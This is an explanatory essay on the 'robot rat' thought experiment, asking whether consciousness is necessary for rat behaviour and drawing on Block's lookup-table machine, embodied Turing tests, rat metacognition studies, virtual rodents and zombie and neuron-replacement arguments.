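# Is consciousness necessary for what rats can do, and why would rats have it if not?

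## What exactly is being asked?

The robot rat is a thought experiment about a machine that behaves like a living rat and passes every behavioural and cognitive test a rat passes, whatever is inside it. Philosophers and scientists use such imagined machines to ask how anyone could tell whether another creature has experiences, and what experiences are for. If a machine could do everything a rat does and feel nothing, a rat's experiences would start to look unnecessary, and we would need to explain why rats have them.

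Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch, philosophers who work on animal minds, introduced the robot rat in this form in *To know if we've created sentient AI* (2023), an essay for the magazine *Aeon*. Scientists who study feeling in animals look for markers, observable traits that raise the probability that an animal is conscious, such as nursing a wound until it heals. Andrews and Birch asked whether the markers that count as evidence of consciousness in rats would count equally in the robot. They answered that in general the markers would not, because a machine can produce one simply by copying creatures that have it. They made an exception for a machine that reproduces an animal's brain neuron by neuron. They thought that if that machine showed the same signs of pain as the animal, the change from carbon to silicon would be no good reason to withhold precautions.

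Andrews and Birch wanted to learn about machines from animals, but the robot rat also raises a question about the animals themselves. The neuroscientist Grigori Guitchounts faced that question in 2019 in the basement of a Harvard laboratory. He had implanted electrodes in the brains of dozens of rats and had come to kill a sick one, known as GRat44. He recalls in *When The Machines Deserve Our Consideration* that he wondered whether there was something it was like to be her, or whether she was a biological machine with no more inner life than his laptop. He had always believed that animals were conscious, but he knew that nothing he had recorded from their brains proved it.

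### Consciousness, and what it is not

Guitchounts uses the usual definition, that a creature is conscious if there is something it is like for that creature to be in the state it is in. Philosophers call this phenomenal consciousness, and it includes seeing red and smelling cheese as well as feeling a toothache. Sentience usually means something narrower, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, such as pleasure and pain. A creature that saw colours but never liked or disliked anything would be conscious but not sentient. Birch, in IEEE Spectrum's *Worry About Sentient AI—Not for the Reasons You Think*, instead follows the philosopher Herbert Feigl in using "sentience" for raw sensation generally, and contrasts it with sapience, the ability to reflect on sensations. He suggests that many animals may have sensations without reflecting on them, and that an AI system might be sapient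 but not sentient.

Intelligence is a matter of what a system can do, such as learn a maze, remember where the food was, or weigh a risk. Flanagan and Polger (1995), in *Zombies and the Function of Consciousness*, call a system informationally sensitive if it picks up facts about its surroundings and acts on them, and experientially sensitive if it also feels something in doing so. A phone camera is informationally sensitive to red, but few people think it experiences the colour.

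Writers often treat intelligence and consciousness as the same thing. *Dawkins* (2026), a post on the blog Why Evolution Is True, notes that Alan Turing designed his conversation test to detect thinking, and then supposes that intelligent thought "can be seen as equivalent to consciousness". The neuroscientist Anil Seth, whom Gardels quotes in *Only what is alive can be conscious* (2026), attributes this habit partly to anthropocentrism, because people define both by the human case, in which they occur together. Perhaps the two are inseparable, but that would have to be discovered. Defining them as inseparable from the start would make it impossible to discuss the robot rat.

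Being awake is also different from having experiences. Seth (2008), in *Functions of Consciousness*, distinguishes an organism's level of consciousness, which runs from coma and general anaesthesia up to full alertness, from the contents that are conscious at a given moment. A wide-awake person believes that the sun will rise tomorrow but seldom experiences believing it, and a dreamer has vivid experiences while asleep. So a robot that ran about all night and lay still by day would match a rat's cycle of activity, but that alone wouldn't show whether it experienced anything.

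Much of the disagreement about such robots is between two views of what consciousness depends on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) defines functionalism as the view that a state is a pain or a thought because of what causes it, which other inner states it brings about and what behaviour follows. On this view, the right internal organisation is enough for consciousness, whatever the material. Biological naturalism is the view that consciousness depends on properties of living systems that computation alone does not supply. *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (Seth, 2025) defends a version in which consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms.

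### Three robot rats

"Passes every test" describes behaviour, and very different machines can fit that description. Let h be everything that has reached a rat's senses up to some moment, and let f be a rule that gives what the rat does next for every possible h. (Real rats are not perfectly predictable, so strictly f should give probabilities.) Any system that follows f is a behavioural duplicate of the rat, however it gets from h to f(h). There are at least three ways to do that.

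The lookup-table rat is a machine whose memory lists every possible history of inputs, with the right movement for each. It finds the entry that matches its own history and makes that movement. Even if its senses could register only ten different inputs in any one second, a table covering two minutes would need 10^120 entries, far more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe.

The network rat runs on an artificial neural network, a large set of simple connected units. A training procedure adjusts the strengths of the connections until the outputs match a rat's. The network has complex internal states that carry information from one moment to the next, but those states need not resemble anything in a rat. Andrews and Birch point out that most AI has a totally different functional organisation from a brain.

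The builders of the emulated rat reproduce the organisation of a real rat's brain, neuron by neuron, in another material, and this reproduces the rat's behaviour too. Nobody is close to doing this for a rat. Andrews and Birch mention a 2014 attempt to emulate a nematode worm's brain and use it to control a Lego robot, and they describe the whole line of research as very early.

A functionalist will judge these machines differently from one another, even though they behave alike, because functionalists care about what happens between input and output. Functionalism arose partly in reaction to behaviourism, the doctrine that talk about the mind is really talk about dispositions to behave. One objection to behaviourism was that a skilled actor can produce all the behaviour of pain without being in pain. In a simple functionalist theory, pain is the state that bodily injury tends to cause and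 that produces anxiety, a desire to be rid of the state and, if nothing overrides them, winces. The emulated rat has such a state if the real rat does. The lookup-table rat doesn't, because it only looks up its responses in a list. A functionalist would want to examine the network rat's wiring before judging it.

Biological naturalists doubt all three, including the emulation. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, interviewed in Forethought's *Consciousness and Competition*, says many of them are driven by the intuition that a simulated rainstorm makes nobody wet. He thinks enthusiasts for digital minds are too casual in assuming that whatever copies a thing's inputs and outputs is that thing, but he still leans towards functionalism. He argues that if your brain turned out to be a computer made of gold, and someone ran the same algorithm on a computer made of silver, the silver one would say it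 was conscious through the same process that leads you to say so, and that process doesn't depend on whether the computer is gold. The argument is strong for brains that are already computers, but biological naturalists dispute, among other things, whether a rat's brain is one in the relevant sense.

Biological naturalism also doesn't rule out every artificial rat. *Meditations on Digital Minds*, commenting on Seth's paper, notes that he leaves room for AI that is "in some relevant sense alive". Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, objects that most of the properties Seth explores might not be unique to living systems.

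### What "necessary" can mean

The claim that a rat's abilities require consciousness is trivial if the abilities are described in terms that already include consciousness. Seth gives the example of introspection, which nothing unconscious can do if it is defined as reporting the content of one's conscious experiences. Similarly, no unconscious machine can pass a test for "feeling afraid of the cat", though it might well pass a test for freezing when the cat appears. The tests for the robot rat have to be of this second kind. That leaves three claims, which differ greatly in strength.

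Consciousness is logically necessary for an ability if the idea of a creature having the ability without consciousness contradicts itself, as the idea of a married bachelor does. It is nomically necessary if the idea is coherent but the laws of nature rule out such a creature. A third possibility is that consciousness is necessary only for animals with evolved brains made of neurons. This would be true if natural selection, which altered the brains of earlier animals a little at a time, could not have produced the ability without experience, even though engineers starting from scratch might.

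Each robot rat bears on only some of these claims. If an unconscious lookup-table rat is coherent, then consciousness is not logically necessary for rat behaviour. But the table would be too large to fit in the universe, so it doesn't show what the laws of nature allow. If someone built a network rat and it was unconscious, it would also show that those laws allow rat behaviour without consciousness. Neither robot would show that evolution could have produced the same abilities without consciousness, because neither evolved.

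Flanagan and Polger distinguish the impossible from the merely far-fetched. Their example is the Pope and Mother Teresa having a picnic on the moon next month, which no law of logic or nature prevents but nobody expects. They think the same is true of zombies, the philosophers' term for unconscious creatures that behave exactly as we do. Zombies, in their view, are logically possible and apparently allowed by the laws of nature, but very unlikely to exist. They are more confident about the laws of nature than their evidence warrants, because they appeal to the laws "as understood so far", and nobody has yet found the laws, if there are any, that connect brains with experience.

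### The argument, step by step

The puzzle about rats comes from a short argument.

1. A machine passes every behavioural and cognitive test that a rat passes.
2. The machine is not conscious.
3. So consciousness is not necessary for the abilities that the tests measure.
4. So there is a puzzle about why rats have it.

Nobody has built the machine in step 1, but a machine that is possible in principle is enough to show that consciousness is unnecessary in principle. The tests do have to be good, because a battery of twenty laboratory tasks leaves out most of what a rat does in a sewer. A machine that passed all twenty might still lack the abilities for which rats need consciousness, if there are any.

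Step 2 raises most of the philosophical questions. Passing the tests can't show that a machine lacks consciousness, since a conscious machine would pass them too, so step 2 has to rest on a view about what consciousness is. One such view is what Saad, in *In Search of a Biological Crux for AI Consciousness*, calls the biological requirement, the thesis that being conscious requires having biological states, at least under the laws of nature. Anyone who accepts it can apply step 2 to every robot without biological states, but a functionalist will refuse to apply step 2 to the emulated rat. Which of the first two steps is easier to accept therefore depends on the machine. It is easy to believe that the lookup table would have no experience, but hard to believe that such a table could exist. The emulation's success on the tests is easy to believe in, and the dispute is over whether it would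 lack experience.

Step 3 follows from the first two if "necessary" means logically necessary or necessary under the laws of nature. It does not follow if the claim is about the animals that actually evolved. Flanagan himself warned, in a passage the 1995 paper repeats, that consciousness could be inessential to highly evolved intelligent life and still essential to our type of it.

Step 4 assumes that rats are conscious, which the machine has no bearing on. Andrews and Birch think that the common ancestor of all mammals very probably was conscious, in which case rats would have inherited consciousness. Some researchers are less sure, and without the assumption there is nothing to explain. Step 4 also relies on the view of evolution in *Is Consciousness a Spandrel?* (Robinson, Maley and Piccinini, 2015), that natural selection acts on what happens inside an organism only through its external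 effects. Selection therefore favors neither of two foraging strategies that look identical from outside, however different the computations behind them. If unconscious foraging would have looked the same, why did the conscious kind appear? In 2026 Richard Dawkins raised a version of this question about machines in UnHerd's *If a machine can make jokes and write poetry* and, according to Why Evolution Is True, reached no firm conclusion about which selection pressures produced consciousness.

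The premise about selection is correct, but "identical from outside" is a hard condition to satisfy. A rat whose brain needs twice the energy to find the same seed has to find more seeds. Two mechanisms can perform equally well in a maze and still differ in how much energy they use, how long they take to grow, or how much an ancestor's brain would have to change to produce them. Selection can act on all of these differences.

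### Unnecessary things can still do work

Step 3 does not imply that consciousness does nothing in rats. Legs, for example, are not necessary for moving about, since carts move on wheels, but a rat moves with its legs and would stay where it was if it lost the use of them. Wheels may also never have been an option for the rat's ancestors, since no known animal has grown them.

Conscious inessentialism is the claim that any intelligent activity done with consciousness could in principle be done without it. Epiphenomenalism is the claim that the brain causes conscious experience but the experience has no effects. The Victorian biologist Thomas Huxley compared it to a locomotive's steam whistle, which has no influence on the engine. Flanagan and Polger defend inessentialism but not epiphenomenalism. They explain that their stories about unconscious creatures describe only how we might have worked,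 and they suspect that consciousness does in fact help humans learn and change our behaviour.

Seth shows that neither claim implies the other. Consciousness could affect behaviour without being necessary for it, just as legs are useful for moving but not essential. It could also be unavoidable but have no effects. Perhaps some behaviour needs a kind of brain activity that inevitably brings experience with it, but the brain activity alone causes the behaviour. In the Forethought interview, Carlsmith sees a difficulty in the first combination. If consciousness has effects, he says, it becomes less plausible that a system with identical behaviour lacks it, because one would expect the absence to make a difference somewhere. That difference may be internal, however. A species that flew without feathers would have something else to hold it up, and an unconscious robot rat would need some other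 mechanism to do whatever experience does in a real rat.

Epiphenomenalism has a strong and a weak form. In the strong form, consciousness has no causal powers. In the weak form, which Seth calls biological epiphenomenalism, it may have effects, but they never helped conscious animals reproduce. His example is the thud of the heart, which a doctor can hear but which probably isn't why hearts evolved.

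Even under the weak form, consciousness could be useful now. As Seth observes, natural selection presumably did not shape human brains for reading, yet people use them to read. Polger and Flanagan (2002), in *Consciousness, adaptation and epiphenomenalism*, warn against treating a trait that is not an adaptation as if it had no effects. Experience might lead a rat to avoid a shock today, however experience first arose in the rat's ancestors.

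## What would a machine have to do to pass for a rat?

What the robot rat must do depends on what "every test" includes. Movement matters most, because a rat needs it for nearly everything else it does. A rat climbs, swims, digs, squeezes through gaps and turns a seed over in its forepaws. It finds its way back to food, learns which foods made it ill, and weighs a meal against the risk of meeting a cat. It plays, fights and mates with other rats, and huddles with them to sleep. Pups are born blind and hairless, and their early experience affects how they behave as adults. A complete test would therefore have to start with a machine that behaved like a pup and continue for the two or three years a rat lives.

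The robot would also have to be bad at the things rats are bad at. Rats forget, get distracted and differ from one another, so a robot that never took a wrong turn in a maze would be easy to spot. The sensible standard is that an observer could not pick the robot out from among twenty real rats except by luck, however long they watched and whatever situation they chose.

### The embodied Turing test

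*Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (Zador, Escola and colleagues, 2023) proposes an embodied Turing test for artificial animals. In Turing's original test, a judge holds typed conversations with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. In the embodied version, an artificial animal passes if nobody can distinguish its behaviour from that of its living counterpart. Each species has its own test, so an artificial beaver might have to build a dam and an artificial squirrel might have to jump through trees.

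One proposal is to develop the machine in stages that roughly follow evolution. Nearly all animals move towards food and away from threats, so an artificial animal would start with that. Later stages would add combining smell with sight, returning to remembered places, and weighing a reward against a danger. Researchers would score the machine against recordings that cover much of a species' ethogram, the catalogue of its behaviours. They could concentrate on control of the body, learning, memory over minutes or a lifetime, or social behaviour.

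Zador and colleagues wanted better AI and were not writing about consciousness. They say in one place that the machine has to match the animal's skill, and in another that its behaviour has to be indistinguishable from the animal's. A robot rat with wheels might reach the cheese as reliably as a real rat, which would meet the first standard but not the second. They also allow the artificial animal to exist only in a simulation, which makes testing much cheaper. But a simulated rat can only be tested on what its simulated world includes, so if the programmers left out smell, nobody can find out whether the rat would follow a scent.

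### Drugs, sleep and brain recordings

Some routine tests on rats are hard to classify as tests of behaviour or of mechanism. Suppose scientists give rats diazepam, a drug that reduces anxiety, and the rats spend more time in the open. The scientists are measuring behaviour, but the drug doesn't reach the rat through its senses. It alters the brain that turns sensations into movements. A robot has nothing for diazepam to act on, so its behaviour wouldn't change and it would fail the test. Its engineers could fit a chemical detector and program the robot to be bolder whenever it detected diazepam. But the scientists could then try another drug, or two drugs together, and every new combination would need another addition unless the engineers copied the chemistry of a rat's brain. As scientists test more drugs, a test of behaviour therefore comes closer to being a test of mechanism.

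Sleep raises the same difficulty. A robot could match a rat's behaviour by lying still for hours and doing badly in a maze after a disturbed night. It could do both without producing anything like the slow electrical waves that electrodes pick up from a sleeping rat's cortex, which are brain activity rather than behaviour.

Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, want recordings included. They are interested in models that explain how brains work, so matching behaviour is not enough for them. Their NeuroAI Turing Test keeps the behavioural comparison and adds one of internal activity. Researchers record from several animals in the same conditions and choose a measure M of how far two sets of recordings differ. They then calculate two collections of distances:

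- animal to animal: M(Xᵢ, Xⱼ) for every pair of different animals i and j
- model to animal: M(Xₘ, Xᵢ) for the model m and every animal i

Here Xᵢ stands for the recordings from animal i, and Xₘ for the activity inside the model. The model passes if a statistical test finds no difference between the two collections of distances and the model's distances are not systematically larger. So an artificial rat would have to differ from real rats no more than they differ from one another.

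This is a sensible standard, but a small experiment makes it easy to meet. With three rats and a symmetrical measure, there are only three animal-to-animal distances and three model-to-animal distances. A rank-sum test, one of the tests Feather and colleagues suggest, cannot give a two-sided p-value below 0.1 with so few distances. At the usual threshold of 0.05, it would show no significant difference however unlike a rat the model was, so only the comparison of averages could reveal the difference.

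The test also covers only the part of the brain that researchers recorded, which may be small. Feather and colleagues found that existing models had roughly reached the animal-to-animal level on one well-known set of recordings from primates looking at objects. They conclude that the field needs harder comparisons. Models did much worse at matching human responses to moving scenes, for example in predicting what would happen next.

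The list should leave out brain recordings when the question is whether consciousness is necessary. If it included detailed recordings from the whole brain, the lookup-table rat would fail. Only something like the emulated rat could pass, and its lack of experience is the hardest to establish.

### A test that rats may have passed too easily

Even a purely behavioural test is hard to design well. For example, one test that seemed to detect metacognition in rats turned out to be passable without it. Metacognition is knowledge of one's own mental states, such as knowing that you have forgotten someone's name. *Metacognition in the Rat* (Foote and Crystal, 2007) used this test and reported the first evidence that rats have metacognition.

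*Comparative Approaches to Metacognition* (Crystal, 2019) describes a test for rats adapted from one that the psychologist Robert Hampton had used with monkeys. A rat heard a burst of noise lasting between 2 and 8 seconds and had to classify it as short or long. Of the eight possible durations, the four up to 3.62 seconds counted as short and the four from 4.42 seconds counted as long, so the ones near 4 seconds were the hardest to classify.

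On two-thirds of the trials, two holes lit up, and the rat could poke its nose into one to take the test or the other to decline it. On the remaining third, only the hole for taking the test lit up. A rat that took the test then chose between two levers, one for "short" and one for "long". The correct lever earned six food pellets and the wrong one earned nothing. Declining always earned three pellets.

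Foote and Crystal reasoned that a rat that knew when it was unsure would decline hard noises more often than easy ones. It should also do worst on hard noises when it could not decline, since it would have to answer even when it would have preferred not to. They found both patterns.

However, the data came from three of the experiment's eight rats. The other five took the test on 97.8% of the occasions when they could have declined. Foote and Crystal thought these five had probably not learned what the holes did, and didn't count them as evidence for or against metacognition. A post on the blog Putanumonit with the same title as the paper, *Metacognition in the Rat*, suggests that the five did understand the experiment. If a rat has probability p of choosing the right lever, taking the test earns it 6p pellets on average. A rat that guesses has p = 0.5, so it averages three pellets, the same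 as for declining. Even a rat that can tell when it doesn't know the answer therefore gets no more food on average by declining.

The post also includes results for the other three rats, read off the paper's graphs. These rats declined about 0%, 40% and 20% of the easiest tests, and 15%, 70% and 45% of the hardest. On the hardest noises, they were right about 75% of the time when they had chosen to take the test and slightly under 50% when they had no choice. Three rats is a small sample, but all three changed in the predicted direction.

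More seriously, the pattern doesn't require metacognition. A rat might simply learn to press one lever after short noises, press the other after long ones, and decline the test after medium ones. It would then be reacting to the noise, not to doubt about its answer. Researchers had thought that comparing chosen and forced tests ruled this out, because a rat that was only avoiding certain noises should classify a 3.62-second noise equally well whether or not it had been allowed to decline.

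In 2008 the psychologist J. David Smith and colleagues showed that this reasoning was wrong. They simulated a rat that follows a simple rule. Each available response has a strength, and the simulated rat makes whichever response is strongest. The "short" lever is strongest after noises that sound like the shortest one and weakens rapidly as they get longer, and the "long" lever does the reverse. Declining always earns the same reward, so it has the same modest strength whatever the noise. If x is how long the noise seems, on a scale where 1 is 2 seconds and 71 is 8 seconds, the strengths in their best-fitting version are:

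- short lever: e^(−0.098(x − 1))
- long lever: e^(−0.098(71 − x))
- declining: 0.110

The important assumption is that hearing is inexact, so the same noise seems longer on some trials than on others. A 3.62-second noise belongs at step 31. Suppose that on one trial it seems shorter, at step 20. The short lever then has a strength of 0.155, which is above 0.110, so the simulated rat correctly presses it. On another trial the noise seems longer, at step 40. The short lever now has a strength of 0.022 and the long lever 0.048, both below 0.110, so the simulated rat declines. If it can't decline, it wrongly presses the long lever.

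Declining therefore removes many of the trials on which the simulated rat has misheard the noise, so its accuracy on the remaining trials goes up. It declines hard tests more often than easy ones, and does better on hard tests when it has chosen to take them. The rule uses only how long the noise seemed, and doesn't represent how likely the rat is to be right.

Crystal and Foote, in *Metacognition in animals*, accepted that the model applies to their data. A robot could therefore pass with three short formulas, and its success would be very weak evidence that it knew when it was unsure. The rats may still have had metacognition. A rat that noticed its own doubts would also decline the noises that seemed to be of middling length, so the experiment can't distinguish such a rat from one that only follows the model.

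### What better tests have found

Foote and Crystal tried again with a method in which rats could choose to hear the noise a second time. Foote's doctoral thesis, *Play It Again* (2010), concluded that the results documented metacognition in rats. But in their 2012 article on the method, she and Crystal said the results were mixed and called the earlier findings into question. *Slow Progress with the Most Widely Used Animal Model* (Templer, 2019) reports that the rats were no more likely to ask for a repeat when the noise was hard to classify.

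The strongest evidence Templer reports comes from an experiment she and her colleagues published in 2017. Nine rats smelled an odour and later could either pick out the same one from several or decline the test. The experimenters then changed the conditions so that the rats could no longer rely on cues in their surroundings to know when declining was the better choice. All nine went on declining when their memory of the odour was weak or when there was nothing to remember, and stopped when the experimenters strengthened the memory. This is hard to explain by a rule tied to particular stimuli, because the stimuli no longer contained the useful information. Templer concludes that the rats were assessing the strength of their own memories, but adds that they need not have been consciously aware of it.

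A rule that responded directly to the strength of a memory trace might still produce the behavior, but it would have to be more elaborate than the one that was enough in 2007. Crystal says researchers should run the simpler models on every new test before claiming metacognition. Changing the conditions after training is also useful for testing machines, because it excludes shortcuts that depend on the training conditions, though other shortcuts may still work.

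Some of the tests have no agreed answer even for real rats. *Rats adaptively seek information to accommodate a lack of information* reports that rats looked behind them far more often in a memory task where they needed to see something there than in a task where they didn't. In *Rats did not show evidence of prospective information-seeking*, Iwasaki and Taniuchi (2023) gave four rats a cue that would disappear before they needed it. Even after long training, the rats explored no more in the area where the cue would disappear than in an area where it stayed available. Until researchers establish whether rats seek information in advance, nobody can build a machine that matches them on this point. A robot rat that did so every time might be cleverer than a rat and fail for that reason.

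### Virtual rodents and robots among rats

In 2023 Zador and colleagues judged that no AI system was close to passing the embodied Turing test. They wrote that no machine could build a nest, forage for berries or care for young. Engineers have made more progress on separate parts of the problem, especially movement.

In *Deep neuroethology of a virtual rodent* (2020), Josh Merel and colleagues built a simulated rat body and trained an artificial neural network to control it. They used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network's connections so that it gets more reward. The network received images from the virtual animal's point of view and information about the position of its body. It learned four tasks: jumping over gaps while running along a corridor, foraging in a maze, climbing out of a hilly bowl, and tapping a ball twice with the right interval between taps. The researchers studied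 the network's activity with methods that neuroscientists use on animals.

In *A virtual rodent predicts the structure of neural activity across behaviors* (2024), Diego Aldarondo and colleagues recorded the movements of freely moving rats and trained a network to make a simulated body reproduce them. They also recorded neurons in two of the rats' brain areas involved in movement, the motor cortex and part of the striatum. The network's activity predicted the activity of those neurons better than any feature of the rats' movements did.

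That is evidence of some internal as well as outward similarity, which is what Feather and colleagues ask for. But being a better predictor than movement is a different standard from being as similar to a rat as another rat is. The achievement was also limited because the researchers supplied recorded movements for the network to copy. It learned how to move the body but did not have to choose what to do, as a real rat does when it crosses its cage out of hunger, curiosity or fear.

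Physical robots have been more useful for studying social behaviour, because live rats can react to them. In *When Rats Rescue Robots* (2018), Laleh Quinn and colleagues found that rats released a small wheeled robot from a trap, and did so more readily if it had behaved sociably towards them. Guanglu Jia and colleagues (2024) gave a rat-like robot patterns of interaction learned from real rats, and reported that it could alter the emotional state of the rats it met.

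These results are weak evidence that the robots came close to passing for rats, even though rats might seem to be the ideal judges. A person may be kind to a robot without mistaking it for a human being, and a rat that frees a plastic machine on wheels may be responding to a few social cues. The noise experiment has the same problem, except that here the rats are doing the testing.

The virtual rodents can run and jump but have no companions, while the robots, which do have companions, cannot climb a drainpipe or handle a seed. No single machine yet has a rat's agility and can also feed itself in an unfamiliar place, build a nest, live in a colony, raise young and keep learning from infancy to old age.

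## Could a system without consciousness pass every test?

No machine can yet do everything a rat does, but the puzzle about rats requires only that such a machine could exist without having experience. Of the three robot rats, the lookup-table rat is the easiest to believe unconscious. It is adapted from a machine that the philosopher Ned Block described in 1981.

### Block's machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block wanted to refute the idea that intelligence is just the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says. He imagined programmers who list every typed conversation of up to an hour in which one side always makes sense. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. It repeats this after each of the judge's sentences, using only conversations that match everything typed so far. The machine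 would converse as well as a person, but Block thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers had done all the thinking.

He also extended the idea to a robot with senses and limbs. This works only if the number of possible inputs is finite, and he argued that very small differences in what reaches the senses can be rounded off because they don't affect the brain or behaviour. He imagined Martians whose eyes send the brain a series of pictures made of black and white dots. The number of possible pictures of a given size is finite, and so is the number of possible sequences of them in a given time. Programmers could in principle write down the right movement to follow each sequence.

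Suppose a robot rat's senses can distinguish 1,000 inputs and register a new one every tenth of a second. That is very crude. A picture made of only ten black or white dots has 2^10, or 1,024, versions, so this rat would see about ten dots and smell nothing. In a test lasting n tenths of a second, the number of possible histories is 1,000^n, which is 10^(3n):

- one minute (n = 600): 10^1800 histories
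- one hour (n = 36,000): 10^108,000 histories
- two years, a short life for a rat (n ≈ 631 million): a number with about 1.9 billion digits

A lookup table covering one minute in the life of a nearly blind rat would be bigger than one covering an hour of conversation, for which Block discusses an estimate of 10^1500 strings. Even if each entry took only one atom to store, the one-minute table would need all the atoms in 10^1720 observable universes.

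Block responded to such numbers by saying that his machine only had to be logically possible, because he was attacking a claim about what intelligence is. He added that the laws of nature might allow it too, if matter somewhere in the universe can be divided without limit, because the tapes could then fit inside a head. Nobody has found matter like that, so the table still bears only on whether consciousness is logically necessary.

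Engineers might try to shrink the table. Most of what happens to a rat makes no difference to what it does later, so they could merge all the histories that lead to the same future behaviour. Each merged entry would represent what does make a difference, such as where the food was, how hungry the rat is and which corridor gave it a shock. Even the merged table would be too long, because a rat with just 1,000 independent yes-or-no memories could be in 2^1000, or about 10^301, different states. The engineers would have to store the memories separately and let them combine to produce behaviour. The machine would then have inner states with causes and effects rather like those of a rat's memories and hunger. It might still feel nothing, but nobody could dismiss it, as Block dismissed his machine, for only looking things up.

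### Is the table itself unconscious?

Block was writing about intelligence, so a further argument is needed to conclude that the machine isn't conscious. The usual one is that the machine does little more than look up entries, and nothing in that process resembles being hungry or afraid.

To fill in the table, the programmers would need to know what a rat would do after every possible history, and they might have to put real rats through many of them. The table would then contain the reactions of animals that had suffered, but it would not itself be in pain. Block tells an apparently true story of a man who played brilliantly against two chess grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves to the other. But he says his own machine is unintelligent because its processing is so simple, not because it copies. It would be just as unintelligent if the same table had come into existence by a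 cosmic accident, with no programmers.

*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, disputes that the processing is what matters. It argues that his machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not its inner workings. Even if this is right about conversation, the argument can't be applied directly to rats, which have no linguistic behaviour. Defending the lookup-table rat's mind, or finding some fault in its behaviour, would require a different argument.

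### Zombie rats

So far, "zombie" has meant an unconscious creature that behaves like a conscious one. Shanahan (2015) notes in *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* that philosophers often mean a creature that is also physically identical to the original. A zombie GRat44 would match the Harvard rat atom for atom but feel nothing. Diazepam would make it bolder and its sleeping brain would produce slow waves, so it would pass the tests that are hardest for a robot.

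The philosopher David Chalmers based a famous argument on creatures of this kind:

1. We can conceive of a creature that is physically identical to a conscious one but has no experience, and we find no contradiction in the idea.
2. If we can conceive of something in this way, it is possible.
3. So such a creature is possible.
4. So the physical facts do not by themselves guarantee experience, which must be something further.

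Many philosophers reject the second premise. Before anyone knew the chemistry of water, a person could have imagined water without hydrogen and found no contradiction. But water is H₂O, so water without hydrogen is impossible. In the Forethought interview, Carlsmith mentions this example and wonders whether something similar might be true of consciousness. Perhaps zombies seem possible only because we don't yet know what experience is.

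Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that zombies are logically possible, not that a rat could do what it does without consciousness under the actual laws of nature. Anyone can imagine a stone that hovers when let go, but gravity makes stones fall. Chalmers himself thinks that laws of nature connect experience with the organisation of the brain, and that zombies therefore don't occur in our world.

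Carlsmith describes such laws as if-then rules, which state what physical or computational properties a system must have for experience to appear. One possible rule is that anything organised like a rat's brain is conscious, and another adds the condition that it be made of living cells. If rats are conscious, every rat that has ever lived fits both rules. Only the first implies that the emulated rat is conscious. We can imagine that machine with experience as easily as without it, so we can't learn which rule is true by imagining it.

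### Replacing a rat's neurons

Chalmers also popularised an argument that an electronic copy of a conscious brain would be conscious. In Shanahan's version, an injection carries billions of tiny robots into the brain. For each neuron, a team of robots works out how it responds to its inputs and then takes over its job. The neighbouring neurons receive the same signals they would have otherwise, so the subject's behaviour never changes. A rat has roughly 200 million neurons, and after that many replacements its brain would be entirely electronic.

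If the animal was conscious at the start, its experience must stop suddenly, fade gradually or continue to the end. A sudden stop would mean that one neuron in 200 million made the difference between normal experience and none. Gradual fading seems even stranger in a person, who halfway through would sincerely insist that red looked as vivid as ever, although their experience of colour had become faint. People who find both outcomes incredible conclude that experience would continue.

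The argument works only if each part can be replaced with something else while everything around it carries on as before, and Carlsmith thinks this claim about physics might be false. Living cells get their energy from a molecule called ATP. Replacing all of it with a different molecule might well stop the cells working, because the rest of the cell evolved to use ATP. Neurons could depend on one another's chemistry in the same way. If so, gradual replacement would be impossible however good the technology became.

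As Carlsmith points out, this would not show that consciousness has to be biological. Surgeons might still be able to remove the whole brain at once and connect the nerves to a computer emulating it. A human patient would presumably wake up and report feeling much the same. But that case lacks the tiny steps that gave the original argument much of its force.

A different objection is that simulated pain might not hurt, just as a simulated rainstorm makes nobody wet. Some functionalists reply that a fork is anything that does a fork's job, whether metal or wood, and that the same is true of minds. Carlsmith thinks this is a bad reply, because a simulated fork is not a fork. He then imagines a machine that passes every touch to a detailed simulation of a fork and pushes back exactly as a fork would, and this machine does begin to look like a fork.

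An emulated rat with a robot body is in a similar position. It eats real cheese and runs from real cats, so its behaviour isn't just simulated. But everyone agrees that a fork is a fork only because of what it does to food and hands, while functionalists and their opponents disagree about whether a rat's pain consists entirely in what its brain does. The example of the rain therefore shows that an emulation might lack experience, and the example of the fork doesn't rule this out.

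Block raised a related worry by imagining a robot double of a person, controlled by a computer that holds a description of the person's psychology and uses it to work out what the person would do. He doubted that manipulating descriptions of someone's emotions amounts to having emotions. To strengthen this doubt, he replaced the computer with a tiny man who reads only Chinese and follows a manual in that language. But he admitted that such intuitions are easy to manipulate. The philosopher William Lycan had pointed out that a visitor shrunk to the size of a molecule inside a living brain would see nothing that looked like experience either.

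### When the subject cannot talk

People talk about their experiences, and something must cause them to do so. Carlsmith argues that if his words are any sign that he is conscious, consciousness must have helped to produce them. As with his gold and silver brains, an emulation of him would also claim to be conscious, through the same process. If the emulation felt nothing, experience would not be needed to explain his claim either.

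Shanahan used this reasoning against integrated information theory. According to this theory, a system is conscious to the extent that its parts affect one another as a whole, which is measured by a quantity called Φ (phi). The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, who devised the theory, and his colleague Christof Koch hold that a perfect simulation of a human brain on a digital computer would experience nothing, because the computer's Φ would be very low. Shanahan imagines that someone secretly replaces Tononi's neurons with such a simulation. The replacement would still defend the theory and insist that he was conscious, and the theory implies that he would be wrong. But Tononi hasn't measured his own Φ, and it doesn't lead him to say that he is conscious, so it is hard to see why he is any better justified than his replacement.

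Shanahan also describes a machine that would be better justified in claiming to be conscious, because it measures its own Φ and makes the claim only if the result is high. If someone replaced its parts with digital ones, it would correctly report that it was no longer conscious. Human brains don't work like that, and presumably rat brains don't either.

Rats make no claims about their experience, so much of this argument doesn't apply to them. The case of the person whose experience fades is implausible mainly because he would be so badly mistaken about his own mind. A rat probably has no opinion about how vivid its experiences are. If they faded during the operation, it would keep choosing the same lever and wouldn't be mistaken about anything.

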